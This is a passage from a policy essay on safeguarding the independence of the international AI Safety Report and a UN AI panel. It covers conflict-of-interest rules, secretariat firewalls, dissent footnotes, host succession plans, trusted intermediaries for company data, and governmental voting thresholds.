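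The InterAcademy Council distinguished a conflict of interest from a strong opinion. A conflict exists when someone could gain or lose, usually financially, from the report's conclusions. The remedy for a strong opinion is to include people who disagree. By that standard, Bengio's public warnings about AI are mainly a reason to appoint authors with other views.

The model rules the reviewers recommended also cover people who would be judging their own employer's work. This matters for the AI Safety Report because the UK AI Security Institute publishes research on AI risks and employs most of the secretariat. Under a recusal rule, the staff in Montréal could handle comments on that research. Such rules are easy to write but harder to apply in a field where many leading experts have worked for AI companies, and public forms may deter some of them.

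Separating an assessment's staff from policy offices addresses unspoken pressure. Tucker and colleagues want a barrier between the UN Panel's scientific work and the UN's digital technology office, which runs the Panel's secretariat and has its own policies to promote. In Britain, such a barrier could mean that secretariat staff do not report to officials who negotiate on AI, or show them drafts before other governments see them.

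The barrier would be weak if those officials still controlled promotions. The IPCC's secretariat staff work for UN agencies, and in June 2012 the governments on the panel clarified how the IPCC could help appraise and recruit senior staff and renew their contracts. Bengio or the advisory panel could have a similar role for staff on Britain's payroll. The British government would then give up some control over its own employees, and a strict barrier might also cut those employees off from the technical colleagues who make the institute a good host.

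### Recording dissent

Recorded dissent limits a chair or host who would prefer to settle disagreements in private. The AI Safety Report's rules already allow it, but only one adviser has recorded a dissent. The Oxford proposal by Morse and colleagues would have gone further by letting a council of 40 governments, elected by the General Assembly, change the UN Panel's text by a two-thirds vote. Any one of those governments could have added a footnote of dissent. Councils representing industry and civil society could have added footnotes too, if their members agreed unanimously.

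Recording an objection in a footnote takes little time because nobody has to negotiate the objection away. But a government can use a footnote to distance itself from a well-supported finding, and readers may mistake the objection for a scientific dispute. To address this, the InterAcademy Council recommended that authors document the range of scientific views they had considered, without having to give each view equal space.

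Publishing every comment and reply would reveal more about a host's influence, but the IPCC's experience suggests it would take a lot of work. Reviewers sent about 90,000 comments on the drafts of its 2007 report, and the authors had to document a response to each. The InterAcademy Council proposed that editors pick out the most important issues for detailed replies, with short replies to other points of substance and none to corrections of style. For the AI Safety Report, these editors would have to come from outside the secretariat, because otherwise the host's staff would decide which objections mattered.

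### Planning for the host to leave

A host can gain influence from the fear that it will leave, even if it never threatens to. Britain has promised to stay on until other countries agree on a permanent home for the AI Safety Report. A handover plan would go further by setting a period of notice, perhaps a year, and naming an institution ready to take over. It would also settle who received the drafts, reviewers' comments, contact lists and website, and whether staff could move with the work.

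An agreement with a host needs a planned replacement as well as an end date. The Global Partnership on AI had no replacement ready when its first agreement with the OECD ran out. The IPCC's mitigation group coped better when the United States abandoned the group's support unit in 2025, partly because it already had an office in Malaysia.

Preparing a successor costs money, since an institution that has never worked on the report cannot take it over at short notice. A succession plan might also make it easier for a government to leave, because leaving would cause less damage and embarrassment. That seems worth accepting, because a host that knows it is replaceable has less power over the outline, as in the earlier invented example of the chair's fallback.

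### Speed, access to models and control by many governments

Staff can adopt some of these safeguards within a normal annual schedule by declaring their interests, publishing reasons for the outline and printing dissenting footnotes. Moving the secretariat, pooling the money and agreeing a new constitution would take years. The IPCC needed almost two years to reform rules that its members already shared. A host could be tempted to use the slow negotiations to justify delaying the quick changes.

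Technical access is harder to replace. AI companies may share more of their data with a government institute that tests their models than with a council of scientists. Pouget and colleagues propose trusted intermediaries, organisations that would collect company data and remove sensitive details before passing it on. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports similar support for a neutral third party at a workshop of 22 experts. The third party would be patterned on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators.

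National institutes could also do the testing and send their results to an assessment based elsewhere. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* describes how UN bodies already compile national reports on epidemics and nuclear safety. Compiling reports costs the UN less than doing the analysis itself, but the reports vary in quality and often arrive late. An assessment that relied on British test results would still depend on Britain's choice of what to test.

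Morse and colleagues suggested making the UK AI Security Institute vice-chair of a UN working group on AI capabilities and risks, on behalf of the network. The arrangement would have given the UN the institute's experience with the AI Safety Report, but it would also have given a leading role to the host whose influence other governments might want to limit.

Participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues expected that involving more governments would make a process more legitimate, but also slower and more open to strategic pressure. They noted that the IPCC's need for consensus had exposed it to pressure from governments with an interest in cautious estimates, and that its reports had tended to understate the pace of climate change.

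How much power a single government has depends heavily on the voting rule. Under the OECD's consensus rule, any one of 38 governments can block a report. Under the Oxford proposal, 27 of the 40 governments on the council would have had to agree to change the experts' text, so any 14 could have prevented a change. Governments have even less power over the UN's scientific committee on radiation, where they supply data and review drafts but do not approve them. Pouget and colleagues doubt that this arrangement would suit AI, because the committee works in a fairly stable field and stays away from economic benefits and safety standards.

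Even a two-thirds rule would let governments delete a finding over the chair's objection, and on the Oxford council 27 governments could have done so openly. British officials can suggest an author or advise on an outline for the AI Safety Report, but under the published rules they cannot delete a finding if the chair objects.
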